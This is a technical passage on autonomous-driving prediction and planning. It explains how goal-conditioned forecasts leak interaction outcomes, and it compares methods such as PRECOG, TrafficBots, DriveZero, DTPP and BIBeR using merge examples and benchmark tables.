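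They also tried adding a training penalty for ending away from the route, and feeding the route into a later stage of the network. Both versions predicted the ego vehicle better than the original model, but neither matched the simplest version. Both were worse planners than the original. On nuPlan's open-loop planning score, the original scored 82.87, the best version 83.59, and the version with late input and the penalty 78.25. Unlike minADE, the planning score counts only the model's most confident trajectory.

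Steiner and colleagues point out that many nuPlan scenes require no difficult routing decisions, so the benchmark may understate the value of a route. In one left turn, the original model planned a path into an oncoming lane, while the version given the route stayed on course. They did not test any version in closed loop.

### What the planner leaves to the model

For a goal at a fixed time, the rules of probability give

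p(Y | X_T = g, C) = Σ_x p(x | X_T = g, C) · p(Y | X = x, C)

where the sum covers every ego trajectory x that ends at g. The forecast for the others is an average of conditional forecasts, weighted by how often logged drivers took each trajectory to that goal. Goal-conditioned prediction therefore assumes that the ego vehicle will reach its goal the way logged drivers did. The model chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed as well as the others' responses.

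Suppose the goal in the merge is to continue along the main road. Every logged driver did that, whether they went first or waited, so conditioning on the goal doesn't change the unconditional forecast of a 34.2% chance that the human yields. If only one trajectory leads to the goal, the forecast is the same as the conditional forecast for that trajectory, including any error from treating the logged driver's choices as if the planner had made them. PRECOG reduces this error by sampling the other agents' decisions independently of the goal.

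Goal-conditioned prediction suits a planner that has a destination but not yet a path. The planner doesn't need to propose a trajectory before predicting how other agents will react, and one query returns both an ego trajectory and forecasts consistent with it. It also needs fewer queries, since a few goals can replace many candidate trajectories, although PRECOG has to run a new search for each goal.

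The forecasts apply only if the ego vehicle drives roughly as the model assumed. If a planner accelerates harder than the logged drivers did, or leaves a larger gap, other road users may react differently along the way, even if the vehicle reaches the same place at the same time. The planner can adopt the model's trajectory, but then it also copies the logged drivers' habits. If it uses its own trajectory, it needs a new forecast for that trajectory, which conditional and interventional prediction provide.

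## When does a goal reveal how the interaction ended?

A planner that adopts the model's trajectory also relies on the model's forecast of how everyone else will behave. That forecast can be too favourable if the model learned from goals copied from a log. Each of those goals is a place the recorded ego vehicle reached, sometimes only because another driver made room.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. For a goal position g at the end of the horizon,

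p(Y = y | X_T = g, C) = p(Y = y | C) · p(X_T = g | Y = y, C) / p(X_T = g | C)

Conditioning on the goal g multiplies the unconditional probability that the others do y by how often logged ego drivers reached g when the others did y, divided by how often they reached g overall. This makes behaviour that helped the ego vehicle reach g more probable and behaviour that held it up less so.

Some of this change is legitimate. If the ego vehicle can reach the goal only by going first, the goal implies that the ego vehicle will go first, and other drivers may react to that. Leakage is any further information in the goal about choices that the other drivers made for their own reasons.

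### The merge with a goal

Suppose the goal in the merge is to be 40 metres past the merge point at 8 seconds. Logged ego drivers always reached it when they went first, but reached it 20% of the time when they waited.

| Human driver | Ego vehicle | Share of logged merges | Chance of reaching the goal | Share of merges that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slows early | goes first | 0.270 | 1 | 57.2% |
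| slows early | waits | 0.030 | 0.2 | 1.3% |
| keeps speed, then brakes in time | goes first | 0.042 | 1 | 8.9% |
| keeps speed, does not brake in time | goes first | 0.028 | 1 | 5.9% |
| keeps speed | waits | 0.630 | 0.2 | 26.7% |

The ego vehicle reached the goal in 47.2% of all merges. The human had slowed early in 58.5% of those merges (0.276/0.472), compared with 30% of all merges. But any early slowing happens before the ego vehicle commits to anything, so a planner can't make it more likely by choosing a goal.

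The forecast danger is 0.028/0.472, or 5.9%. If the planner makes sure of reaching the goal by going first whatever the human does, the danger is 28%. The forecast is even lower than the 8.2% obtained by conditioning on going first, because it includes merges in which the ego vehicle waited safely and still arrived on time.

The forecast danger could be even lower, at zero, if every close pass forced the ego driver to brake and miss the goal, because the merges that reached the goal would then include no close passes.

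*Breaking Habits* (2025) describes the same problem in a much simpler setting, a small game with a key and a door. The agent always picks up the key before it reaches a certain square, so standing on that square predicts a reward. But an agent placed directly on the square may not have the key, and then the prediction fails.

### How the arrival time matters

A goal reveals more about how the interaction ended when going first and waiting give very different chances of reaching it. Let r be the chance of reaching the goal after waiting, divided by the chance after going first. In the merge, the forecast probability of early slowing is then (0.27 + 0.03r) / (0.34 + 0.66r).

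| r | Human slows early | Ego vehicle goes first | Forecast danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 100% | 8.2% |
| 0.2 | 58.5% | 72% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 51% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 2.8% |

At r = 1 the goal reveals nothing, and early slowing returns to its true rate of 30%. The forecast danger is a poor measure of leakage here. It falls as the goal reveals less, because the forecast then includes more ego vehicles that wait.

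How much a goal reveals should depend on the horizon, though this is an inference, not a measured result. One second into the merge, the ego vehicle is still on the ramp, in roughly the same place whether it will go first or wait. A goal at that moment has r close to 1 and reveals almost nothing about the order. At 4 seconds, an ego vehicle that went first may be on the main road while one that waited is still on the ramp. A goal just past the merge point then has r close to 0, and giving it to the model almost amounts to telling it who went first.

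A later goal leaks less only if something hides the delay. Suppose waiting costs the ego vehicle 2 seconds at 15 metres per second, which leaves it 30 metres behind. If it then stops in the queue at a red light where it would have stopped anyway, its final position says little about the merge. On an open road it stays about 30 metres behind, although differences in drivers' speeds blur the gap. If positions vary around their averages with a standard deviation of σ metres, following a normal distribution in both cases, and the goal is the average position after going first, then

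r = exp(−30² / (2σ²))

This gives r = 0.01 for σ = 10 and r = 0.61 for σ = 30. An 8-second goal can therefore reveal a lot or only a little about how the interaction ended, depending on the road.

Removing the arrival time usually brings r close to 1, because an ego vehicle that waits will also reach the goal eventually. The exception is a goal that the ego vehicle might never have reached. For example, a goal in an exit lane shows that somebody let the ego vehicle change lanes before the exit.

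The PRECOG results loosely fit this reasoning, because in two-vehicle scenes the goal improved the other vehicle's forecast more at 4 seconds than at 2. But the 2-second forecasts came from simulated traffic and the 4-second forecasts from real recordings, so the horizon may not explain the difference. A cleaner experiment would vary the goal's time within the same scenes. The masks used by Ngiam and colleagues could do this by revealing the ego vehicle's position at a different time step, if the model were trained on such goals.

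### Replacing the goal with a destination

In *TrafficBots*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2023) removed the time from the goal. Their system simulates traffic by using one learned policy to control every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. They point out that a road user's last recorded position often isn't their destination, since a car may be waiting at a red light or a pedestrian may be halfway across the road when the recording ends.

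A policy given this position as its goal can learn to stop because it has reached the goal, although the real driver stopped because of the light. The goal distorts what the policy learns about its own behaviour here, whereas in the merge it distorts the forecast of someone else's. Both happen because the last position depends on the traffic as well as on the driver's intention.

Zhang and colleagues gave each road user a destination instead. Their software chooses it by extending the recorded path along the map and picking a piece of road or lane further on. A road user that reaches its destination continues without one. To forecast from the past alone, the model has to predict the destination from the map and the road user's earlier movement.

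The table compares four versions on Waymo data. The final error comes from forecasts with six guesses. The other columns count only vehicles and come from simulations in which each road user received the destination or goal derived from its recording.

| Input to the policy | minFDE | Collisions | Red lights run | Stops for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 3.66 m | 11.5% | 1.31% | 19.1% |
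| Neither | 3.80 m | 11.8% | 1.29% | 19.3% |
| Goal from last position | 3.44 m | 12.3% | 1.35% | 20.2% |
| Same goal, kept after arrival | 3.83 m | 15.1% | 1.40% | 23.3% |

Taking the goal from the last position gave the most accurate forecasts, but the vehicles drove worse than with no goal. Keeping the goal after arrival made the driving much worse, as one would expect if the policy had learned to associate reaching a goal with stopping. The other differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues give a single value for each version with no measure of variation between training runs, so the table is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

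*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) had already reported that driving policies able to see the car's own past trajectory did better on validation data than policies without that history, but drove worse.

Destinations also carried little information. The TrafficBots model had a minADE of 1.292 metres when given the true destinations and 1.291 when it predicted them itself. Giving it the autonomous vehicle's entire recorded future reduced the error only to 1.281, so this model may make little use of such inputs. Still, a destination that doesn't specify timing reveals little about how the interaction ended and adds little to the prediction.

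Hidden variables inferred from the future can also reveal the outcome. TrafficBots gives each road user a "personality", a set of hidden variables meant to capture driving style. During training, the software infers it from the whole recording, including the future. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the personality to hold more information, the simulation reproduced recorded scenes more closely, and the miss rate fell from 0.42 to 0.24. But forecasts from the past alone got worse, apparently because the model had memorized futures. Their minADE rose from 1.49 to 1.65 metres, and collisions in simulation rose from 11.5% to 12.9%. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) warns more generally that hidden variables learned from the future can contain information about random events that a policy can't reproduce.

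### When a planner counts on luck

A forecast that overstates cooperation does more harm once a planner acts on it. A popular way to learn from recordings is to train a model on what people did in the cases that ended well, then condition it on the same outcome. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows when this works.

Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that learns the recorded behaviour perfectly. Under those assumptions, the policy reliably reaches a goal if, and only if, learning that the goal was reached doesn't change the forecast of how the environment responds at each step. In the notation for the merge, the condition is

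p(y_t | x_<t, y_<t, C, X_T = g) = p(y_t | x_<t, y_<t, C)

The merge goal fails this test because the probability of early slowing is 58.5% on the left and 30% on the right. For this reason, Paster and colleagues consider some common goals, including final states, unlikely to work well.

The consequences for a planner can be calculated. Suppose it imitates only the logged drivers who reached the goal:

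- If the human slowed early, those drivers went first 98% of the time, compared with 90% in the whole log.
- If the human kept speed, they went first 36% of the time, compared with 10%.

On the road, the human still slows early only 30% of the time. The planner would therefore go first in 54% of merges and pass dangerously close in 10% of all merges. It would reach its goal in 63%, assuming that a vehicle that waits still has a 20% chance of reaching it. The model, however, forecasts a dangerously close pass in only 5.9% of merges and arrival at the goal in all of them. More data would not help, because the planner has already learned exactly what the successful drivers did. The only difference is that, by luck, the human slowed early more often for those drivers.

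Paster and colleagues give a gambling example with the same structure. One action always pays 1, and another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A model asked for a payoff of 1 takes the gamble a third of the time, because a third of the recorded payoffs of 1 came from it. The model's average payoff is −0.17.

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested this error in driving in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. In their first, deliberately simple example, the ego vehicle follows another car for 10 seconds. Half the time, the lead car brakes as late as it can to stop just before the 70-metre mark; otherwise, it speeds up. The ego vehicle cannot tell which will happen. It earns points for distance and loses 100 points for a crash.

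The training data came from controllers ranging from timid to aggressive, some of which crashed. The comparison included Decision Transformer, which receives a desired return (a score for the whole drive) and produces actions to match.

| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best controller | 68.9 | 100% |
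| Decision Transformer, return tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Separate models for the ego vehicle and its surroundings | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

When conditioned on the highest return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leader braked. Conditioning on a position instead could cause the same failure. The ego vehicle can cover close to 100 metres in 10 seconds only if the leader doesn't brake, so no recording in which it travels that far in that time contains a braking leader.

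Villaflor and colleagues propose the method in the fifth row. It separately learns a set of possible ego behaviours and a set of possible responses from the surroundings. It then combines them into up to 256 pairs and chooses the ego behaviour whose worst outcome is best. This stops the planner from assuming a favourable response. In the merge, the method is safe but resembles the frozen robot, because it would wait every time the human had not yet slowed. The worst result of going first in that case is a close pass.

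The bias was harder to see in broader tests in the CARLA simulator. On routes through an unfamiliar town with dense traffic, Decision Transformer completed 92.0% of drives when conditioned on the highest return, against 95.3% for plain imitation and 96.3% for the separate models. IQL, a method that learns how good each action is on average, completed 99.0%. On a more varied benchmark with lane changes, conditioning on the highest return led to 1.7 collisions per kilometre, against 4.6 for imitation, though results varied widely between training runs. Conditioning on a hand-tuned return scored slightly higher there than the separate models, 70.4 against 68.5. Optimism can therefore be disastrous in a scene where the outcome depends on one unpredictable driver, yet barely affect an average over many scenes.

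### Logged goals in simulated traffic

Many new planners learn in simulation by trial and error (reinforcement learning), but their goals can still come from driving logs. Whether these goals reveal how the interaction ended depends on what controls the other vehicles.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a planner trained with one or two goals taken from the ego vehicle's recorded future positions. The software picks later positions more often, and half the time it tries to move the goal to a nearby lane centre. The planner earns a reward when it first comes within 1.5 metres of a goal, at any time during a 22-second episode. Because the goal has no set arrival time, it should reveal less about how the interaction ended than a timed endpoint would.

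In half of the training worlds, the surrounding traffic replays the log. A driver who made room for the ego vehicle in the recording does so again, and the goal comes from the ego driver in that same recording, so the goal is still connected to the outcome. In the other half, most vehicles follow the intelligent driver model, which responds to gaps and speeds. These simulated vehicles don't act on the recorded drivers' private intentions, so the goal can reveal little about what they will do.

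Leakage can return if a learned policy drives the other vehicles and they also receive logged goals. If another driver slowed during a recorded merge, that driver's last position is further back than it would otherwise have been. A simulated driver with that position as its goal may also drive more slowly. The ego vehicle's goal comes from the same recording, so it predicts this slower driving even though the simulation doesn't replay the recorded motion.

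*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trains by self-play, meaning that one policy controls many vehicles at once and learns from their encounters. If the user starts a scene from a log, each vehicle's goal is its final position in that log. Arrival counts only if the vehicle is travelling below 3 metres per second, so the goal's location also affects where the vehicle slows down.

However, none of the policies in the paper were trained this way. The software placed vehicles at random and chose goals by following connected lanes forward from each vehicle. It also hid the goal from 30% of vehicles, so the policy had to learn to drive without one. With random starts and goals, there is no recorded interaction for a goal to reveal. The resulting planner still did well on nuPlan. According to Wu and colleagues, three competing self-play methods, PPO, HR-PPO and SPACeR, take both starting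 positions and goals from logs.

On the road, goals have to come from a route. *DriveZero* uses two points along it. The far point is 12 seconds ahead at the current speed, and at least 60 metres ahead unless the route ends sooner. The near point is half as far. At 15 metres per second, they are 180 and 90 metres ahead. The software recomputes both points at every step.

A point 12 seconds ahead at the current speed is where the ego vehicle would be if nothing delayed it. This point contains no information about how an interaction will end, but a model trained on timed endpoints would treat it as if it did, because in logs such endpoints come mostly from drives in which others kept out of the way. A planner that always submitted such points would get an optimistic forecast in every scene, including merges where the human driver was about to keep speed. *DriveZero* avoids most of this problem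 because its goals have no arrival time.

*DriveZero* also compares near and far goals, but the results don't isolate the effect of leakage. Training only on the later of two logged positions, and testing on the far route point, lowered the average nuPlan score from 91.92 to 89.18. Later positions may reveal more about the recording. But replacing the near point with the far one also lowered all six scores of an already trained planner, so at least part of the drop probably occurs because a distant point gives little information about where to steer next.

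### Tests and remedies

The most direct test keeps the place fixed and changes the time. A developer could request forecasts with the ego vehicle 40 metres past the merge at 8, 10 and 12 seconds. If the predicted chance that the human driver slows in the first second rises as the deadline gets earlier, the goal is probably revealing how the interaction ended. The test requires a model trained on goals at different times, because otherwise the change may only show that the input is unfamiliar. An earlier deadline can also make the ego vehicle accelerate at once, and the human driver may respond to that, so the comparison should end before the ego vehicle's motion differs between forecasts.

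The same comparison works with two different goals. In the merge, exact conditioning gives early slowing a probability of 58.5% if the ego vehicle reaches the goal and 4.5% if it doesn't, when both should be 30%. One can also train two networks to predict the others' next movement from everything so far, one with the goal and one without. If adding the goal improves predictions on new recordings, the goal contains information about the others' choices. As with the Shapley test for full trajectories, some of the improvement may be legitimate, because the other driver may have seen a turn signal that isn't in the log.

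These tests all examine forecasts, but in a reactive simulator a developer can also count how often the planner reaches the goals it is given. The goal-conditioned planner in the merge predicts that it will arrive every time but would arrive 63% of the time. Paster and colleagues test their models similarly by comparing the return they request with the return the models achieve.

Their remedy is to learn a different kind of goal. One network sorts recordings into groups, and a second uses the group label to help predict the environment's next state. Training favours labels that describe what the agent did but don't improve that prediction. The model then conditions on a group's average return, so a lucky result doesn't make the behaviour behind it look better than it is. Against an unpredictable opponent in the game Connect Four, this raised the average result from 0.80 to 0.99, where 1 is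 the maximum. It would be harder in traffic, because a good driver's actions depend on what the others do, so a label that describes those actions can easily reveal the others' choices.

Lanes, routes and untimed destinations are simpler, as are goals chosen independently of what happened in the recording. *DriveZero* uses such goals to train its final, camera-based planner. It gives the simulated driver alternative goals in the same scene and uses the resulting trajectories as training examples. The planner's score on the NAVSIM benchmark rose from 93.61 to 94.41, which the paper attributes to more varied training examples. The surrounding traffic still follows the recording, so it can't respond to the new trajectories.

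A planner that needs a timed goal can still use one if the model samples other road users' decisions without regard to the goal, as PRECOG does. The forecast must also allow the ego vehicle to arrive late, because in some of the sampled futures no one makes room for it.

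## What if the ego vehicle can revise its plan?

If the ego vehicle is allowed to arrive late, its motion depends on what the other vehicles do, and no single trajectory describes its future. Most planners already revise their plans during the drive. On nuPlan, a planner computes a new trajectory every tenth of a second, and the vehicle follows only the first part of each one. The ego model in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also discards the rest of its trajectory and generates a new one whenever the positions of the surrounding vehicles update, so it doesn't need a perfect long-term forecast.

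Conditional and interventional forecasts describe how other road users behave when the ego vehicle follows one fixed trajectory. A vehicle that can revise its plan follows a policy, a rule that determines its next movement based on how the scene has developed so far.

### Forecasts for a policy

The probability of a whole future was a product of the others' responses r_t and the logged driver's choices c_t. To forecast for a policy, replace the logged driver's choices with the planner's own rule:

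p(x, y | do(π), C) = Π_t r_t · π_t

π_t = π(x_t | x_<t, y_<t, C)

Here π_t is the probability that the rule picks movement x_t given everything that happened before step t. If the rule always follows x regardless of what the others do, the result is the interventional forecast for x. If the rule matches the logged drivers' behaviour, π_t equals c_t and the result is the unconditional forecast.

A step-by-step model can compute the forecast for a policy by overwriting the ego vehicle's predicted movement, as it does for a fixed trajectory. After each step, the software applies the policy to the simulated traffic and uses the result as the ego vehicle's next movement.

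Suppose the ego vehicle in the merge can start to move over and then pull back. Suppose also that the human driver reacts to the start of the manoeuvre just as they would to a completed one, and early enough that the ego vehicle can still pull back if they don't brake.

| Plan | Ego vehicle goes first | Dangerously close |
|---|---|---|
| Go first whatever happens | 100% | 28% |
| Wait whatever happens | 0% | 0% |
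| Go first only if the human slows early | 30% | 0% |
| Start to merge, pull back unless the human makes room | 72% | 0% |

The first and last plans start with the same movement. A planner that scores only fixed trajectories gives that movement a 28% risk and never makes it, even though it will replan a tenth of a second later and could pull back. When choosing the first movement, the planner has to account for its ability to revise the plan later, because replanning more often doesn't solve this problem.

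The zero in the last row is optimistic because the ego vehicle may pull back too late. If that happens one time in five, the danger is 0.28 × 0.2 = 5.6%. The human may also be less willing to brake for a car that can still pull back. If the chance of braking drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the ego vehicle goes first in 58% of merges and pulls back in the rest.

The conditional forecast of 8.2% is also correct for one policy. A planner that watches the human and decides as the logged drivers did would have a close pass in 8.2% of the merges where it goes first.

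### Who adapts to whom

Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems*, sort planners by which side adapts to the other. Four of their types make predictions explicitly, and each fits one of the prediction tasks fairly well:

| Type | What the planner expects of other drivers | Closest prediction task |
|---|---|---|
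| Human leader | They do what the forecast gives, whatever the ego vehicle does | unconditional |
| Robot leader | They respond to a fixed ego trajectory | conditional or interventional |
| Joint optimization | They follow the same overall solution as the ego vehicle | joint forecast that includes the ego vehicle, often with its goal |
| Co-leader | They respond in uncertain ways, and the ego vehicle responds in turn | interventional, for a policy |

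The review illustrates the types of planner with a lane change next to another car. A human-leader planner treats the other car's forecast as fixed, finds no safe way across and stays in its lane. A robot-leader planner expects the other car to brake if the ego vehicle moves over slowly, so it moves over. A joint planner picks the combined future that is best for both cars, and the other car brakes in that future too. Neither the robot-leader planner nor the joint planner prepares for a driver who doesn't brake. A co-leader planner would move over only as far as it could while still being able to retreat, then wait to see how the other driver reacts.

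Hagedorn and colleagues therefore call human leaders underconfident and robot leaders overconfident. Whether a robot leader is overconfident depends on its forecast. With the correct interventional forecast for the merge, it would calculate a 28% risk and wait, which would be too cautious. It becomes overconfident if it uses the conditional forecast of 8.2%, or if its model returns only the most likely response, that the human makes room.

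The review also points out that if the solution to a joint optimization depends on the ego vehicle's goal, it implies that everyone else will behave in a way that lets the ego vehicle reach that goal. A goal copied from a log can produce the same optimism, but here it can arise even when the goal comes from a route. PRECOG avoids this problem by sampling the other drivers' decisions without regard to the goal, and it is closer to a co-leader than most goal-conditioned models are.

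### Planning for more than one outcome

A planner with several forecasts for the other agents can guard against the worst of them. It finds the worst outcome for each ego trajectory, then picks the trajectory whose worst outcome is least bad. This method ignores how likely the outcomes are, and in the merge it always makes the ego vehicle wait.

Contingency planning uses the probabilities, but only for the part of the future that the planner can still change. Hagedorn and colleagues write one common version as a cost to minimize, which in the notation used here is

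J(x) = max_y cost_short(x, y) + Σ_y p(y) · cost_long(x, y)

The first few seconds of the plan have to be safe under every forecast, however unlikely. After that, the planner minimizes the average cost across the forecasts, because it will have more information by then and can switch to another continuation. Starting to merge meets the safety requirement as long as the ego vehicle can still pull back.

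The planner has to decide how long the shared first part should last. In *CoPlanner* (2025), all continuations share one short-term ego trajectory up to a branching time and separate afterwards. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, explains that branching early makes the plan less cautious but is unsafe if the other driver's intention is still unclear at that moment. If the branching time lies beyond the horizon, the plan never branches and has to suit every forecast, as a fixed trajectory does.

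For example, a plan for the merge might branch after 1 second when the human's reaction only becomes visible after 1.5 seconds. In the plan, the ego vehicle pulls back in exactly the 28% of cases where it needs to, but at 1 second it can't yet tell which cases those are. The plan therefore relies on information the ego vehicle won't have, which is the same mistake that whole-trajectory conditioning makes about the other drivers.

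Some newer methods optimize the branching time. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) uses several branching times because different drivers' intentions become clear at different moments.

### Contingency plans from a learned model

In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) removed the branching time, so their planner can respond to the other drivers at every time step. Their main example is a left turn across the path of an oncoming car that may or may not yield. The best fixed plan is to wait outside the intersection until the car has passed. A better policy is to enter the intersection, which shows the other driver that the ego vehicle plans to turn, and then either turn or wait depending on the response. They call this active contingency, because the ego vehicle's first move helps reveal how the other driver will respond.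 A passive contingency planner also prepares for several outcomes, but assumes that it can't influence them.

The planner uses the same kind of model and search as PRECOG, and its score is PRECOG's plus a penalty for violating constraints. Fixing the ego vehicle's random draws gives a policy rather than a trajectory, because the same draws lead to different paths when the other driver behaves differently. The car carries out one step of the policy, and then the planner starts again.

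Rhinehart and colleagues compared this search with two others. One looks for a fixed ego trajectory and samples the others' behaviour as if the ego vehicle had no effect on it. The other chooses the ego vehicle's and the human's trajectories together, as if the planner controlled both. They also tested MFP, an existing learned forecaster, by using it to score sampled ego plans. All the methods drove left turns, right turns and overtaking in the CARLA simulator, with 30 test runs for each manoeuvre.

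| Planner | Reached the goal | As fast as an expert, with no near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent policy | 83 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Fixed trajectory, others unaffected | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Ego vehicle and human chosen together | 82 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| Sampled plans with MFP | 55 of 90 | 27 of 90 |

The fixed-trajectory planner always arrived, but it was slow because it waited for the other car every time. Planning for both cars was fast but led to near-collisions when the human didn't yield.

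The differences are large, but the test suits the method unusually well. Scripts controlled the other car, and similar scripts produced the training data. Hagedorn and colleagues call the benchmark simplistic for this reason. The scripted human decides whether to yield only after the robot has started its manoeuvre, so the training data contain nothing like the early slowing in the merge, where the human decides first and the logged driver takes advantage of it.

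### DTPP's two trees

Huang, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *DTPP*, build on the tree planner by Chen and colleagues, which groups possible futures into stages. A trajectory tree holds the ego vehicle's options, and a scenario tree holds the forecasts for the others. The planner works through an 8-second horizon in two stages:

1. It generates up to 30 ego trajectories for the first 3 seconds, with different target speeds on up to three lanes.
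2. A network forecasts how the other vehicles respond to each one.
3. A learned cost function scores the results, and the planner keeps the best five.
4. It extends each of these with six continuations to 8 seconds and repeats the forecast and the scoring.
5. It works backwards from the end of the tree to find the first-stage trajectory that leads to the lowest cost.

DTPP encodes the scene once, then passes the whole ego tree to the last part of the network, which makes the forecasts for all 30 branches together. A mask prevents the branches from affecting one another and, within each branch, later ego motion from affecting earlier forecasts. The network therefore meets the causal-consistency requirement of Chen and colleagues.

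A complete planning cycle took 98 milliseconds, compared with 91 for an unconditional predictor and 599 for an early-fusion predictor that ran once per branch. The cycle took 200 milliseconds when the planner kept every trajectory after the first stage instead of only the best five.

The planner drove better with the conditional forecasts, although they were slightly less accurate than the unconditional ones, with an average error over 8 seconds of 1.18 metres against 1.05. The comparison is a little unfair to the conditional model, because it forecasts reactions to the plan that DTPP selected, while the recording shows reactions to what the logged driver did. *INTERACT* offers another explanation, that predictors like this one share their capacity with planning and often perform worse than dedicated prediction models.

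In the planner by Chen and colleagues, the scenario tree can contain several responses to the same ego movement, and the planner can choose a different continuation for each. DTPP forecasts only one response to each ego branch, because its tree branches only where the ego vehicle has a choice. For the merge, it would forecast either that the human makes room or that the human doesn't, and would have no plan for the other case. Its second stage gives the ego vehicle more manoeuvres to choose from, but no fallback. Hagedorn and colleagues classify DTPP as a co-leader, but in this respect it is closer to a robot leader that replans often.

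The 3-second first stage also means that the ego vehicle in the tree can't revise its plan until second 3, even if the human's reaction is visible after 1 second. The tree includes a pull-back at second 1 only if one of the 30 initial trajectories happens to contain it, and a vehicle following that trajectory would pull back whether or not the human made room.

### BIBeR's rounds of best responses

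*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner called BIBeR, which starts from marginal forecasts and then works out the interaction by assuming that each driver chooses the best response to the others. A marginal predictor supplies five possible trajectories for each surrounding vehicle, with a probability for each. A rule-based generator supplies 128 trajectories for the ego vehicle, all weighted equally at first. Each trajectory covers 4 seconds.

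The planner then goes through the vehicles one at a time, starting with the ego vehicle. It gives each of a vehicle's trajectories a reward R for progress and comfort, minus penalties for colliding with or coming too close to the others' trajectories, in proportion to their current weights. It then updates the trajectory's weight w:

w ← w · exp(c · R)

Here c is a confidence value between 0 and 1. After ten rounds, the ego vehicle takes its highest-weighted trajectory. Repeating the updates should bring the weights close to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no driver could do better by changing only their own choice.

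The merge has two such equilibria. In one the ego vehicle goes first and the human yields, and in the other the ego vehicle waits and the human keeps speed. Suppose that going ahead is worth 1 to either driver, giving way is worth 0.5, a conflict costs 3, and c is 1. A simplified calculation with two options for each driver then gives:

| Starting forecast that the human yields | Ego vehicle goes first after ten rounds | Human yields after ten rounds |
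|---|---|---|
| 34.2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 72% | 97% | over 99% |

The first row starts from the original log, and the second from a log in which ego drivers always went first. The human behaves the same way in both logs, and going first regardless is equally dangerous, at 28%. The starting forecast reflects the habits of the logged ego drivers, so it differs between the rows, and the rounds of best responses amplify that difference to near certainty.

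The confidence value, c, is meant to catch such errors. For each surrounding vehicle, BIBeR uses Bayes' rule to compute how likely it is that its updated forecast fits the observed motion better than the original does. If the human driver has not been behaving as the game predicts, c falls and the forecast stays close to the original. In the second row, a confidence of zero would keep the forecast at 72%. Going first would then be worth 1 − 3 × 0.28 = 0.16, less than the 0.5 for waiting, so the ego vehicle would wait.

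This check needs time to work. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared is only 1.5 centimetres behind its constant-speed position after a tenth of a second, so a single update gives little evidence of whether the driver is yielding. In tests with learned simulated drivers, the confidence check improved the time-to-collision score, most clearly in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other measures.

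BIBeR also worked better with marginal forecasts than with joint ones, although joint forecasts are usually more realistic. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that a joint forecast already fixes who goes first, so the planner can't choose the order that suits the ego vehicle. Being able to choose is useful if the other driver is undecided, but if the driver has already decided, the joint forecast may be right and the planner's preferred order may be unrealistic.

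### Sampling several reactions to each plan

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (August 2026) presents a planner that addresses the bias of robot leaders. According to the paper, planners that condition forecasts on ego trajectories, including DTPP, tend towards aggressive driving because they predict that other road users will adapt.

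The planner starts from its previous plan and randomly varies the controls to create many candidate trajectories. It groups similar candidates and sends one from each group to SMART, the step-by-step forecaster that *INTERACT* also uses. SMART generates several different futures for the other vehicles for each of these candidates, and the planner uses all of these futures to estimate the probability of a collision. It adds a penalty for this risk, with a large extra penalty above a set threshold. The new plan is a weighted average of the candidates' controls, with far more weight on candidates with lower total penalties. The car carries out the first step of the new plan, and the planner repeats the process.

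A plan that depends on other drivers yielding still shows some risk, because some of the sampled drivers don't yield. The paper also describes the planner as active, on the grounds that an assertive move often provokes a clear reaction, which narrows the forecast to fewer futures and lowers the estimated risk.

The tests used three kinds of nuPlan scene, with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. Four simplified versions used the same forecaster and the same planning method. The paper reports 20 runs of each version in each kind of scene. Results for two of the three were:

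| Version | Ramp merge: collisions | Ramp merge: time | Left turn: collisions | Left turn: deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 0% | 8.3 s | 0% | 5% |
| Forecast ignores the ego plan | 10% | 11.5 s | 5% | 15% |
| Forecast uses only the previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s | 5% | 10% |
| One reaction to each plan | 20% | 7.5 s | 10% | 20% |
| Probabilities of reactions stay fixed | 15% | 9.1 s | 10% | 30% |

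On the ramp, all three simplified versions that took the ego plan into account merged faster than the one that ignored it but had more collisions, as expected of robot leaders. Considering several reactions to each plan removed the collisions, and merging took less than a second longer than with the single-reaction version.

These results come from few runs, however. With 20 runs, 20% is four collisions, and a planner with none could still have a true collision rate of up to about 14%. In the third kind of scene, a merge into an adjacent lane, the full planner completed 75% of merges and the other versions completed 37.5% to 62.5%. One of those versions completed 56.25%, which isn't possible with 20 runs but fits 16. That would mean the full planner completed 12 merges and the best alternative 10.

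Two features of the method also limit how much it can reduce the bias. First, it scores every candidate as a fixed trajectory. A candidate that starts to merge and continues is penalized for every case in which the other driver doesn't yield, and the score ignores the chance to pull back. A mild preference for moves that provoke clear reactions may lead the planner to start the merge anyway, and it can still pull back when it replans. But it doesn't plan in advance for pulling back, as Rhinehart and colleagues' method does.

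The second concerns the probabilities. SMART already draws likely futures more often than unlikely ones. According to the paper's equations, the planner then also weights each drawn future by its probability, so the probability counts twice. In the merge, with one trajectory for each outcome, the 28% chance of danger would fall to 0.28² / (0.28² + 0.72²), or about 13%. Giving every drawn future the same weight would avoid this.

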